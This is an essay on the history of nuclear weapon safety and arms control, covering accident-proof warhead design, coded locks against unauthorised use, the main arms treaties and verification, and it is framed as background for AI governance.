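# Engineering and diplomacy in reducing nuclear risk, and what this implies for AI governance

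## How nuclear weapons could be used against everyone's wishes, and where engineers can act

Nuclear risk reduction means making it less likely that a nuclear weapon explodes, whether by accident, by mistake or in war. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy but proposed no way to check on them (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Diplomats spent the following decades negotiating over nuclear tests, missile numbers and the spread of the weapons to new countries. Meanwhile, engineers and scientists built switches and locks for warheads, repaired warning systems, and set up the seismometers and satellites that let countries monitor one another. People who work on governing artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this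 record for precedents.

### Inside a warhead

A nuclear explosion needs a growing chain reaction in fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which either split more atoms or escape through the surface. In a warhead at rest, too many neutrons escape to sustain the reaction, so the core is subcritical. A layer of chemical explosive surrounds the core. If it goes off evenly on all sides, it squeezes the atoms closer together, fewer neutrons escape, and the core becomes supercritical. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, shows this change in two drawings, one just before firing and one just after. In most modern warheads, the first nuclear explosion triggers a second stage, which gets much of its energy from fusion.

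The remaining part is electronic. Arming makes the weapon ready to fire, fuzing determines when it fires, and firing sends an electrical pulse to the detonators in the explosive. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *With redesigned ‘brains,’ W88 nuclear warhead reaches milestone*, a single assembly does all three in the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles, and it unlocks only when it receives the correct code and detects the physical signs of a genuine flight. Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including the path that carries electricity to the detonators. That path gives engineers the most room to prevent an unwanted explosion.

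### Always and never

The official American requirement, given in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, is that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it and never detonate in any other circumstances. Engineers shorten this to "always/never".

NTI's *Risky Business* puts the usual reliability requirement for nuclear weapons at 0.9 or above, so the military accepts up to one dud in ten. For safety, the Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident.

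The two demands conflict, as the history of the core shows. Crews of the early bombs kept the fissile material apart from the explosive until shortly before use, so until then a bomb could burn or crash without any chance of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to the sealed pit, a core permanently enclosed within its explosive. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that sealed weapons needed far less maintenance and suited forces that had to stand on alert. This helped the services meet the demand for "always", but everything necessary for a nuclear explosion now sat in one case all the time, which removed the simplest guarantee of "never".

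Smaller versions of the same tradeoff appear throughout weapon design. A switch that stays open in a fire to prevent detonation may also fail to close in a war. Explosives that resist shock and heat are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones, so they don't fit in some weapons. Outside the warhead, keeping missiles on high alert lets them launch before an incoming strike arrives, which supports deterrence but leaves less time to discover that the warning is false. In a passage reproduced on the web page *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan credits the phrase "always/never dilemma" to his colleague Peter Feaver and writes that military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

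### Five routes to disaster

In an **accidental detonation**, a bomber crashes or a truck catches fire, and the warhead on board produces a nuclear explosion. This has not happened. Donnell counts 32 American accidents in which the chemical explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped, and none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. The technical remedy is detonation safety, the design features that stop a weapon producing a nuclear explosion in an accident. The political remedy is to expose fewer weapons to accidents. For example, a government can order an end to airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. B-52s on airborne alert crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material.

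**Unauthorised use** occurs when someone who has access to a weapon but no authority to use it sets it off, such as a rogue officer or soldiers who have seized a base. Engineers try to prevent this with use control, and the best-known device is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. Procedures also help, such as the Department of Defense's requirement that at least two trained and vetted people be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. The political questions are who may give the order, how far down the chain of command that power passes in an emergency, and whether to station weapons on an ally's soil.

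**Leaders could order a launch on a false warning.** Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to detect missile attacks. Under a policy of launch on warning, leaders fire after a warning but before the attacking missiles land, which gives them minutes to decide. A research rocket or a faulty computer chip can trigger a false warning. Safe warheads and coded locks don't help, because the weapons work as intended and the person ordering the launch is authorized to do so. Engineers can reduce the risk through better equipment and dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics should both show the attack. Governments can also give up launch on warning, keep hotlines open and tell each other about rocket launches in advance. Relations between countries matter too, since officers who already expect war are more likely to mistake an ambiguous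 signal for an attack.

**Deliberate war, fed by arms racing and mistrust.** Even a war that a government chooses to start can arise from a situation neither side wanted. Two governments can build up their arms until each fears losing its weapons unless it strikes first. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) distinguishes crisis stability, the absence of incentives to attack with nuclear weapons, from arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build more of them. It judges that both are getting harder to achieve and that the paths to escalation are becoming more numerous and complex.

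Satellites and seismometers can reduce the ignorance that feeds such a war by showing each side what the other has built and tested, so that neither has to arm against its worst guess. No device removes the motive for the war, however. The political measure is an agreed limit, and the clearest example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It restricted defences, on the reasoning that a country whose missiles can still get through has less reason to build more of them.

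**Theft or covert attack.** A group might steal or build a weapon, and a state might secretly give such a group material. The *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), an American government guide, warns that a non-state group with enough fissile material could build the simplest type of bomb. It adds that detectors are of limited help, because radiation falls off with the square of distance, and beyond about ten metres the gamma rays and neutrons from a shielded source are usually hard to tell from natural background. The best protection is therefore to secure the material with vaults, guards and accurate records. Nuclear forensics, the laboratory analysis of material or debris to learn its origin, is also a deterrent, because states have more reason to guard their uranium if they expect investigators to trace it.

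Much of that uranium and plutonium is in other countries, so engineers need diplomats to negotiate access. In 1998 the US Department of Energy began working with Russia's customs service to install radiation detectors at Russian border crossings. The programme has since spread to more than 60 countries.

*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a framework from the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, divides the subject differently, into four pathways: doctrinal use (in line with a state's declared policy), escalatory use, unauthorised use and accidental use. The UNIDIR definitions quoted by Peczeli (2023) place non-state actors under unauthorised use, together with rogue officials. This grouping makes sense for a study of who decides, but is less helpful for a study of remedies, because a coded lock may stop a rogue officer but does nothing about a group that builds its own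 bomb from stolen uranium.

One route to unintended nuclear use can also lead to another. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 interrelated scenarios, some of which begin with a nuclear detonation outside any war, such as a terrorist attack. During a crisis, an accidental explosion at an air base could be mistaken for the start of an attack. A switch that prevents the accident also removes that trigger for war, so any estimate of what engineers achieved has to include such indirect effects. Little evidence is available for such an estimate. Baum and colleagues could assemble only 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, and theirs may be the largest such collection.

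### What counts as engineering and what counts as diplomacy

Engineering contributions are devices, instruments and methods of analysis that lower the chance of nuclear use or supply evidence others can act on, along with the work of designing and maintaining them. Diplomacy is the bargaining through which governments accept limits on their weapons or their secrecy. It usually ends in a treaty, but in 1991 Washington and Moscow announced matching cuts, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, which had no legal force and no means of verification. A government's orders to its own forces, such as grounding its bombers, are political decisions but not diplomacy, because no other state has to agree.

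The line between engineering and diplomacy is fairly clear within a country's own arsenal. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, describes safety, security and use control, three disciplines that grew up around American weapons. The United States could pursue all three without Soviet agreement. The line is less clear when instruments have to monitor another country's territory.

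The test-ban treaty of 1996 relies partly on seismometers to detect underground nuclear tests. Its protocol, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, specifies 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and lists them in an annex. Engineers decide how the stations work, but the treaty text determines which stations are on the list. Under the treaty, an international data centre processes the signals, and the member states make the final judgement on what an event was. Diplomacy has so far failed to bring the treaty into force, but it has got most of the monitoring network built. CTBTO (2025), the organisation building the network, reported that 301 of the 321 planned stations of all types were installed by June 2025.

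People, like equipment, can be hard to classify as technical or diplomatic. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in 1958, scientists from East and West met to work out how to police a test ban, and the Western delegation insisted that the agenda was purely technical. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by Scoville, a participant, reads in places like the record of a negotiation. The West's first design called for about 650 control posts and the Soviet one for 100. They settled on 160 to 170, after agreeing to design for explosions of five kilotons (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT) instead of one. The delegates could use seismology to work out roughly how many posts a given threshold required, but not to decide which threshold to accept. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the result and said progress depended on both the ability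 to establish effective controls and the willingness of countries to accept them.

### The main treaties, 1963 to 2026

The list below covers the principal treaties that nuclear-armed states signed. Dates up to 2019 follow the *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook*.

| Signed | Treaty | What it does, and what became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water; in force since 1963 |
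| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from acquiring the weapons; in force since 1970 |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Restricts missile defences to two sites a side, later one; the US withdrew in 2002 |
| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement | Freezes launchers for long-range missiles, for five years |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Caps underground tests at 150 kilotons; in force only from 1990 |
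| 1979 | SALT II | Caps missile launchers and bombers; never in force, though both sides complied until 1986 |
| 1980 | Convention on Physical Protection | Sets rules for guarding nuclear material; in force since 1987 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Eliminates ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the US withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | START I | Limits each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers; in force from 1994 |
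| 1993 | START II | Would have cut warheads further; never in force |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear explosions; never in force |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty (SORT) | Commits the US and Russia to further reductions; in force from 2003 |
| 2010 | New START | Limits long-range forces again; in force from 2011, expired in 2026 with no successor |

Problems with verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, explain some of the gaps in this list. Washington and Moscow first discussed a complete test ban, but the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The United States ratified the 1974 treaty sixteen years later, when new verification protocols made that possible.

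Better instruments would not have saved some of the other treaties. SALT II stalled in the US Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The INF Treaty had far more intrusive inspections than any arms control treaty before it, but it collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and their joint commission failed to settle the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from that case that governments should raise such complaints early and in private, because positions harden once they become public.

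## Stopping a weapon from exploding by accident

American engineers needed money from Congress and approval from the armed services to make warheads safer against accidents, and they often waited years for both.

### Four accidents

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. According to the Defense Department's account, which Donnell reprints, one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, the other fell free and broke apart on impact, and nothing exploded. Stevens adds that searchers dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but did not recover one part, which contained uranium. The Air Force then bought an easement that prohibits digging there without permission.

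Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety reviews at Sandia, gave a more alarming account of the accident in a classified memo in October 1969, which Weaver retells in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a ready/safe switch, was set to "safe" and kept the firing signal from the explosive. Jones called it "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" and noted that bombers had carried weapons with such switches already closed, because of shorted wires or human error.

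Jones wrote the memo *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb* eight years after the crash to argue a case. The count of three failures out of four comes from that memo, not the official account. Classification rules kept Stevens from describing what the laboratories found in the wreckage. Stevens does disclose that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's behaviour in such an accident, and that kits were on their way to the Air Force but had not been installed. This supports Jones's general worry. After the crash, the military put that type of bomb into storage until crews had installed the modification.

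Goldsboro exposed a flaw in the design of some safety devices. They closed their switches when they sensed acceleration or a change in air pressure, because designers assumed that only a real attack would produce these. But a bomb that falls from an aircraft that is breaking up goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway during an exercise at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, struck a concrete box and caught fire. Parts of the weapons burned, and the contamination stayed close to the aircraft. Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that the designers had not foreseen severe cold followed by intense heat. They had designed weapons for a list of specific hazards, and no such list could be complete.

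Two crashes then spread plutonium over a wide area. Near Palomares in January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Searchers recovered a third bomb from the sea in April. At Thule in January 1968, impact and fire destroyed all four bombs on another B-52, and workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The Air Force ended airborne alert immediately afterwards. The absence of any nuclear yield is some evidence that the designs were sound, but a handful of cases can't show that the chance of a nuclear explosion was as low as one in a million.

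### The 1968 limits

A fire, a bullet or a hard landing can set off a warhead's chemical explosive without a signal from the electronics. The detonation then usually starts at one spot and pushes the core sideways instead of squeezing it evenly, so little or no chain reaction should follow. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at any one point in the explosive has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The design of the nuclear parts must ensure this without a separate safing device.

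Stevens describes calculations that put the chance of a nuclear yield at about one in 1,000 if the explosive went off at one particular spot. Multiplying that by another one in 1,000, for the chance that a detonation would begin at that spot, gave the required one in a million. The words "given a detonation" in the April 1968 requirement closed this loophole by ruling out the second factor, so a design had to pass at its worst point.

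The Pentagon had set its limits for the electrical side a month earlier, at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime and one in a million per accident. These limits apply until the weapon receives its arming signal. They are called the Walske criteria after Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission. Older requirements gave the limit only as "one in 1,000,000", without specifying whether it was per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal.

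Walske set the limit for each weapon by starting from a total risk that a government could defend. With about 10,000 weapons, a lifetime chance of one in a million each would add up to one in 100 for the country, which no official could accept in public. A chance of one in a billion each would bring the total down to one in 100,000. Pentagon analysts in the 1950s had been far more tolerant, at least for atomic bombs. According to Weaver, they assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended ceilings of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

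Walske also told the Commission that he expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons.

### Meeting a figure that nobody can test

Testing alone can show with 95 per cent confidence that a part fails less than once in 1,000 times, but this takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million times takes about three million. Many of these tests would destroy the part, and Wolfgang notes that they would require far more parts than were ever built for the weapons themselves.

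Designers therefore put independent barriers in series. If each of two barriers fails in one accident out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Designers count on a third barrier only in normal conditions, where it brings the figure to one in a billion. But if one accident in 10,000 crushes both barriers at once, the weapon's failure rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the limit, however good each barrier looks separately. For this reason, designers use two different types of barrier. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, say that each barrier should ideally also have its own built-in point of failure, but that a warhead often has no room for this.

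Stevens, who set up the Sandia group that developed the new approach, distrusted such arithmetic. He had watched analysts claim probabilities with eleven zeros for accidents that had no statistics. His staff tested a computer program on the circuit of an imaginary electric cooker, chosen to avoid secrecy rules, and found far too many possible failure paths to examine. He decided that the new design must not depend on probabilities. Engineers should be able to put the safety parts on a table, say how each would behave in a fire, and invite sceptics to prove them wrong. The figure of one in 1,000 for each barrier is therefore a judgement supported by tests and physics, not a measured frequency.

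Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia heated the plastics that surrounded its circuit boards and found that, over a certain range of temperatures, they charred and began to conduct electricity, so short circuits between neighbouring wires were to be expected. Engineers could no longer assume that melting solder would break the circuit in a fire, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. When a high-current test ruined a board from the W72, a warhead then entering production, Sandia's managers had production halted and the few finished units recalled and fitted with fuses.

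### Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety

This work led to a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. Sandia's engineers conceived it in 1969 and had developed it by 1972. It relies on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means enclosing the parts that can fire the detonators in a metal barrier, which keeps out stray electricity as a car body protects its passengers from lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. A working weapon must let electricity in at some point, so the barrier has small openings, each covered by a strong link, a rugged switch built to stay open, and so block current, in an accident. Engineers make strong links from moving mechanical parts because, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*, such parts behave very predictably when something goes wrong. The electrical strong link in the W76-1, a current submarine warhead,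 has about 250 pieces, which workers assemble by hand.

Incompatibility means that the switch closes only in response to a signal that stray electricity is unlikely to produce. On older bombs, a small motor moved the ready/safe switch and ran on 28 volts, the aircraft's ordinary supply voltage, so one loose wire could arm the weapon. A strong link responds only to a unique signal, typically 24 pulses in a set order. Each pulse drives one of two small motors or solenoids, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Engineers choose sequences that look nothing like the regular pulses found in electrical equipment. The mechanism locks after a single wrong pulse, so a sparking wire can't keep producing pulses until it happens to match the sequence.

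Most weapons have two strong links with different signal patterns. One needs a signal that expresses human intent, which the weapon doesn't store anywhere until someone deliberately arms it. The other needs evidence that the weapon is following its planned trajectory. Sandia insisted on using separate hardware, the permissive action link, rather than the strong links to keep out intruders. This was partly because a crew may need to unlock a weapon well before launch, whereas a safety switch should close as late as possible.

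Inoperability covers accidents violent enough to break the barrier. It relies on a weak link, a part the weapon cannot fire without, which is designed to fail before the barrier does. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the charge for the detonators, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature.

### One warhead in a fuel fire

Wolfgang works through an example in which a truck carrying a warhead crashes, pulls down a power line and catches fire. The crash may have crushed the ordinary safety switch that protects the warhead in daily handling, so the designers assume that it no longer works. Insulation chars, and current from the power line reaches the exclusion region, but the metal barrier keeps it out. Both strong links at the barrier's openings stay open, because the current contains neither of the patterns that would close them. At this stage the strong links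 alone provide the one-in-a-million protection.

As the heat keeps rising, the barrier and the strong links eventually soften, and nobody can say how they will behave after that. By then the capacitor has melted, so even if current gets in, the warhead can no longer store the charge that fires the detonators and is permanently disabled. Engineers call this the thermal race. Wolfgang compares it to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire, where the ice cream must melt first.

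Plummer and Greenwood admit that in the earliest hardware, a local hot spot might damage the strong link while the capacitor still worked, because the two were not always side by side. The cables to the detonators were another weakness, since current that reached them directly would bypass the strong links. For two weapons, the Livermore laboratory developed a strong link at the detonator itself, which keeps a small explosive pellet out of line until the correct signal arrives. Without the pellet in place, the detonator cannot set off the main charge.

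All of these measures work by blocking electricity. The fire can still reach the explosive directly. If the explosive detonates, only one-point safety prevents a nuclear yield, and the blast may still scatter plutonium.

### Explosive that resists fire and shock

Insensitive high explosive addresses that last danger because it rarely detonates in an air crash or a fuel fire, whereas conventional explosive is highly likely to. It has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), so a weapon needs more of it, which adds weight and bulk.

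A fire-resistant pit has a heat-resistant shell around the plutonium. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995) explains that it makes little sense on a missile, because the shell can't reliably withstand burning rocket propellant, which reaches about 2,000°C, compared with about 1,000°C for burning jet fuel. The shell is also useless if the explosive detonates. Mello cites an estimate that the consequences of scattering plutonium are about a hundred times worse in an explosion than in a fire. On that estimate, insensitive explosive would remove about 99 per cent of the danger, and a fire-resistant pit could remove only part of the rest.

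To gain range and yield, the Navy gave up this protection in the W88, the warhead it chose in 1983 for the Trident II submarine missile. The warheads sit close to a rocket stage whose propellant can detonate.

### Years of delay

The B61-5 bomb became the first weapon with ENDS in 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015), and all later designs had it. But the ageing F-4 fighters that carried the B61-5 in Europe had no equipment to send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as practicable, but the Air Force preferred to use a bypass switch on the bomb's case when loading. As a result, for part of the B61-5's service, bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two strong links out of action.

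Older weapons were made safer much later. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark found it "distressing" that the government had known the technical remedies since 1973 but started modifying weapons only in 1984. By 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS. The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood loaded beside runways. From 1974 specialists warned that an engine fire or a crash by another aircraft might scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Air Force did not take it off the alert bombers until 1990, after the problem became public.

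The services objected mainly on grounds of reliability, the "always" in always/never. The Army had made the same objection in the late 1950s to sensors for missile warheads. Cost was another obstacle. New weapons came first in the improvement budget, and planners preferred to let old ones reach retirement rather than rebuild them. Pentagon policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which left the services much room to decide which safety measures qualified. Many officers also took the clean safety record as proof that existing practice worked.

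Sandia's engineers answered that too few weapons had been through accidents for the record to prove much. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show visiting officials how wires on opposite sides of a warhead might come into contact. Weaver writes that the laboratories, like the military, were reluctant to undertake a costly refit. In the 1960s, Tom Brumleve of Sandia's Livermore branch wrote a paper called *Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety*, which pointed out that many more people worked on reliability than on safety. His managers recalled the paper from circulation and kept one copy on file.

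### The Drell panel and its critics

The House and Senate armed services committees asked for an independent review in 1990. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, chaired the panel, which reported to the House Armed Services Committee that December. Faster computers had recently allowed the laboratories to simulate a warhead accident in three dimensions instead of two. The simulations showed that an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely than previously thought for some warheads. The unclassified text doesn't specify which warheads or how much more likely.

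The panel wanted ENDS on every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft. It asked for a review of missiles without these features, especially Trident II. Officers from the service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and concern for their careers could influence their judgment. The panel proposed "red teams" from outside each design group, with direct access to the two responsible cabinet secretaries, and argued that in any dispute the burden should be on proving a weapon safe.

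Five years later, in a paper for Tri-Valley CAREs, a citizens' group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, Mello argued that no further redesign was warranted. Aircraft had been involved in 84 per cent of serious accidents, and President George H. W. Bush had taken the bombers off alert in 1991. The Navy had stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with their warheads already attached. Refitting the W88 with insensitive explosive would cost more than $3 billion. Changing the nuclear parts across the planned arsenal might take two dozen test explosions when the US government wanted a test ban. Without tests, the new designs would be less reliable. Making thousands of new cores would also endanger workers, probably more than the change would protect the public. Mello suspected that the laboratories promoted safety mainly to keep their funding.

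By then Drell had reached a similar view about the nuclear parts. He and Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer who had pressed for safer weapons since the 1960s, advised against changing those parts under a test ban. They judged that a strong non-proliferation regime would do more for safety worldwide.

Mello's argument is convincing on plutonium, because keeping bombs off aircraft removes most of the danger without any new design. He was too confident about the firing circuits, which he considered a solved problem because the weapons without ENDS were being retired. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons being kept in the stockpile still had no strong links operated by a unique signal, and little or no space for them. Engineers could fix this without changing the nuclear parts, so it doesn't defeat his case against redesigning those parts, but it does weaken his reliance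 on official assurances. In the 1960s, military spokesmen had called an accidental nuclear explosion "essentially impossible" even though bombs still had switches that a stray 28 volts could close.

Refurbishment has since closed most of the gap. Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that modern weapons in the American stockpile all follow the ENDS principles. Most of the specialists at a workshop that year worried more about cost, command and control, and cyber security than about accidents. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the B61-12, then the newest version of the bomb, would have better strong and weak links, but that the programme had shelved more ambitious safety proposals because of their cost and the time they needed.

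### Other countries' weapons

Far less is public about the other nuclear powers. Britain had a Nuclear Weapons Safety Committee by 1990, and the Drell panel modelled one of its proposals on that committee. British and American scientists ran joint field trials on the spread of plutonium in 1963, and a 1958 defence agreement lets the two governments share some safety knowledge. No published record comparable to the American one exists for Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so outsiders can't tell how many of their warheads have anything like a strong link.

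In the mid-1990s a Sandia study and a NATO research workshop considered whether the five recognised nuclear powers should exchange safety practices. According to Weaver, both favoured informal contacts over a summit and saw two main risks. An exchange might reveal more than safety information, and a rival whose weapons became safer might feel able to keep them at higher readiness. Weaver thinks such contacts could go further, particularly with India and Pakistan.

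## Coded locks against unauthorised use

Strong links keep a fire or a short circuit from arming a warhead, but they don't stop a person who wants to set it off. The signal that closes a strong link isn't secret (Bellovin, 2004, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*). Use control keeps unauthorised people from using the weapon, mainly through a coded lock called a permissive action link (PAL). Launch authority, meaning who may order a nuclear strike, is separate and is set by law and presidential directives.

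### American bombs on allied runways

In the 1950s the US government feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but lacked political support for an army large enough to counter it. It relied on nuclear weapons instead and stationed many of them with its NATO allies. Under American law only the president could authorise their use, and American soldiers kept formal custody. In practice, allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs attached.

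Late in 1960, a group from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its scientific adviser. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he described seeing four loaded aircraft ready to leave at five minutes' notice, guarded by one American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the four pilots climbed in, and decided the arrangement was ridiculous. The committee called American custody of the weapons fictional and asked for new arming methods that would prevent misuse.

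Sandia had already developed a suitable part for safety purposes. According to Stevens, nuclear demolition charges were a problem because they never undergo the acceleration or fall that a sensor could check for. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that operated only after receiving a series of electrical pulses from outside. Sandia staff briefed Agnew on this work in 1960, and after the tour he realised that the switch could also keep a weapon locked until someone with authority supplied the pulses. He and Don Cotter of Sandia demonstrated a model to the Joint Committee. In rehearsal the model had shown a green light where they expected red, so they changed their commentary to match.

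Three high-level committees studied the idea for the Pentagon in 1961, and some concluded that physical security was enough. The services insisted on changing the name from "Prescribed" to "Permissive" Action Link. Stevens connects this with the quarrel between civilians and the military over who controlled the weapons.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

President Kennedy ordered the locks in National Security Action Memorandum 160, or NSAM-160, on 6 June 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the order and the memo behind it, by his science adviser Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

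- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- stopping American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone madman and would deter troops from acting without orders. Protecting a seized weapon would take further work on a mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

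Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes for installing the locks. The smallest would have cost about $3 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, in American or allied hands, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected installation to finish in August 1964.

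The military strongly opposed the locks. Agnew recalled that officers took them as a sign of distrust and asked what would happen if the code never arrived. He replied that they weren't supposed to act without an order anyway, so waiting for a code changed nothing. But a code is one more thing that can get lost or garbled on the way to a unit under attack. Wiesner answered that the code could travel wherever a launch order could. If necessary, the president could also release it in advance to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the old state of readiness. This met the objection, but it also meant the protection could disappear in a crisis, when the danger of unauthorised use was greatest.

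Installation took far longer than Wiesner had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the programme that priority in March 1963. According to Bellovin, some weapons in the region still had no PAL in 1974, when the army and air force of either Greece or Turkey apparently confronted each other over American weapons. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

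### What is known about the lock

The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Some covered the socket for a plug that the crew needed to arm the weapon. Later versions had four digits, so that two people could each hold half of the combination.

Electromechanical locks followed. Category A, for missiles, took a four-digit code (five in some accounts), which the crew entered through a portable box plugged into the weapon. Category B, for bombs, let the crew enter the code from the cockpit, and also relock the weapon or change its code. Later models limited the number of wrong attempts. Category D takes six digits and accepts several different codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons. Other codes are used for training or for disabling the weapon. Category F takes twelve digits.

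Designers worried more that a thief would bypass a lock than that they would find its code. A Los Alamos memo of January 1961 describes a prototype with a coded receiver in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach, connected by cable to a socket near the surface. The receiver keeps the arming circuits disconnected until the right code arrives through the cable. A thief could cut off a lock attached to the casing, but to reach this one they would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it.

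A skilled person could wire around the early permissive action links (PALs), and designers gave some of them false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. By 1964 the Livermore laboratory had shown that a weapon could disable itself when someone tampered with it. In later designs a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole weapon, and piercing it causes damage that only the factory can repair. One weapon designer described bypassing a PAL as very difficult.

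### What Bellovin infers

The inner workings of PALs are secret. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who never held a security clearance, reconstructed them from public documents, and he admits he knows nothing definite. He guesses that the first electromechanical PALs used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines. There is better evidence that the newest ones contain a microprocessor.

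He also considered whether the code might decrypt the detonators' timing, so that the explosive couldn't fire correctly without the code. He found no published evidence for this, and since modern weapons have only two detonation points, there would be little timing information to hide.

Bellovin thinks it more likely that a PAL interrupts the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The 1961 memo supports the general idea but puts the break earlier, in the circuits that charge the weapon's capacitor. A break there avoids the need for a switch for each detonator, and one early bomb had 92. It also keeps the capacitor uncharged, and a bomb with a charged capacitor is already dangerous. Several of Bellovin's sources hint that the PAL controls one of the strong links, which is hard to reconcile with Sandia's insistence on separate hardware for PALs and strong links.

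### The chance of guessing a code

A six-digit code has a million possible values. The number of attempts a PAL allows is not public, but if it is ten and the code is random, a thief who never repeats a guess has a one in 100,000 chance of success. With twelve digits, the chance falls to one in 100 billion.

The limit on attempts matters as much as the number of digits. Without a limit, a thief who took ten seconds per attempt could try every three-digit code in under three hours and every six-digit code in about 116 days. With the limit, guessing is hopeless, and a thief would do better to attack the wiring or the people who hold the code. The calculation also assumes that the code is secret, which was long disputed in the case of American missiles.

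### Weapons without a PAL, and missiles with other locks

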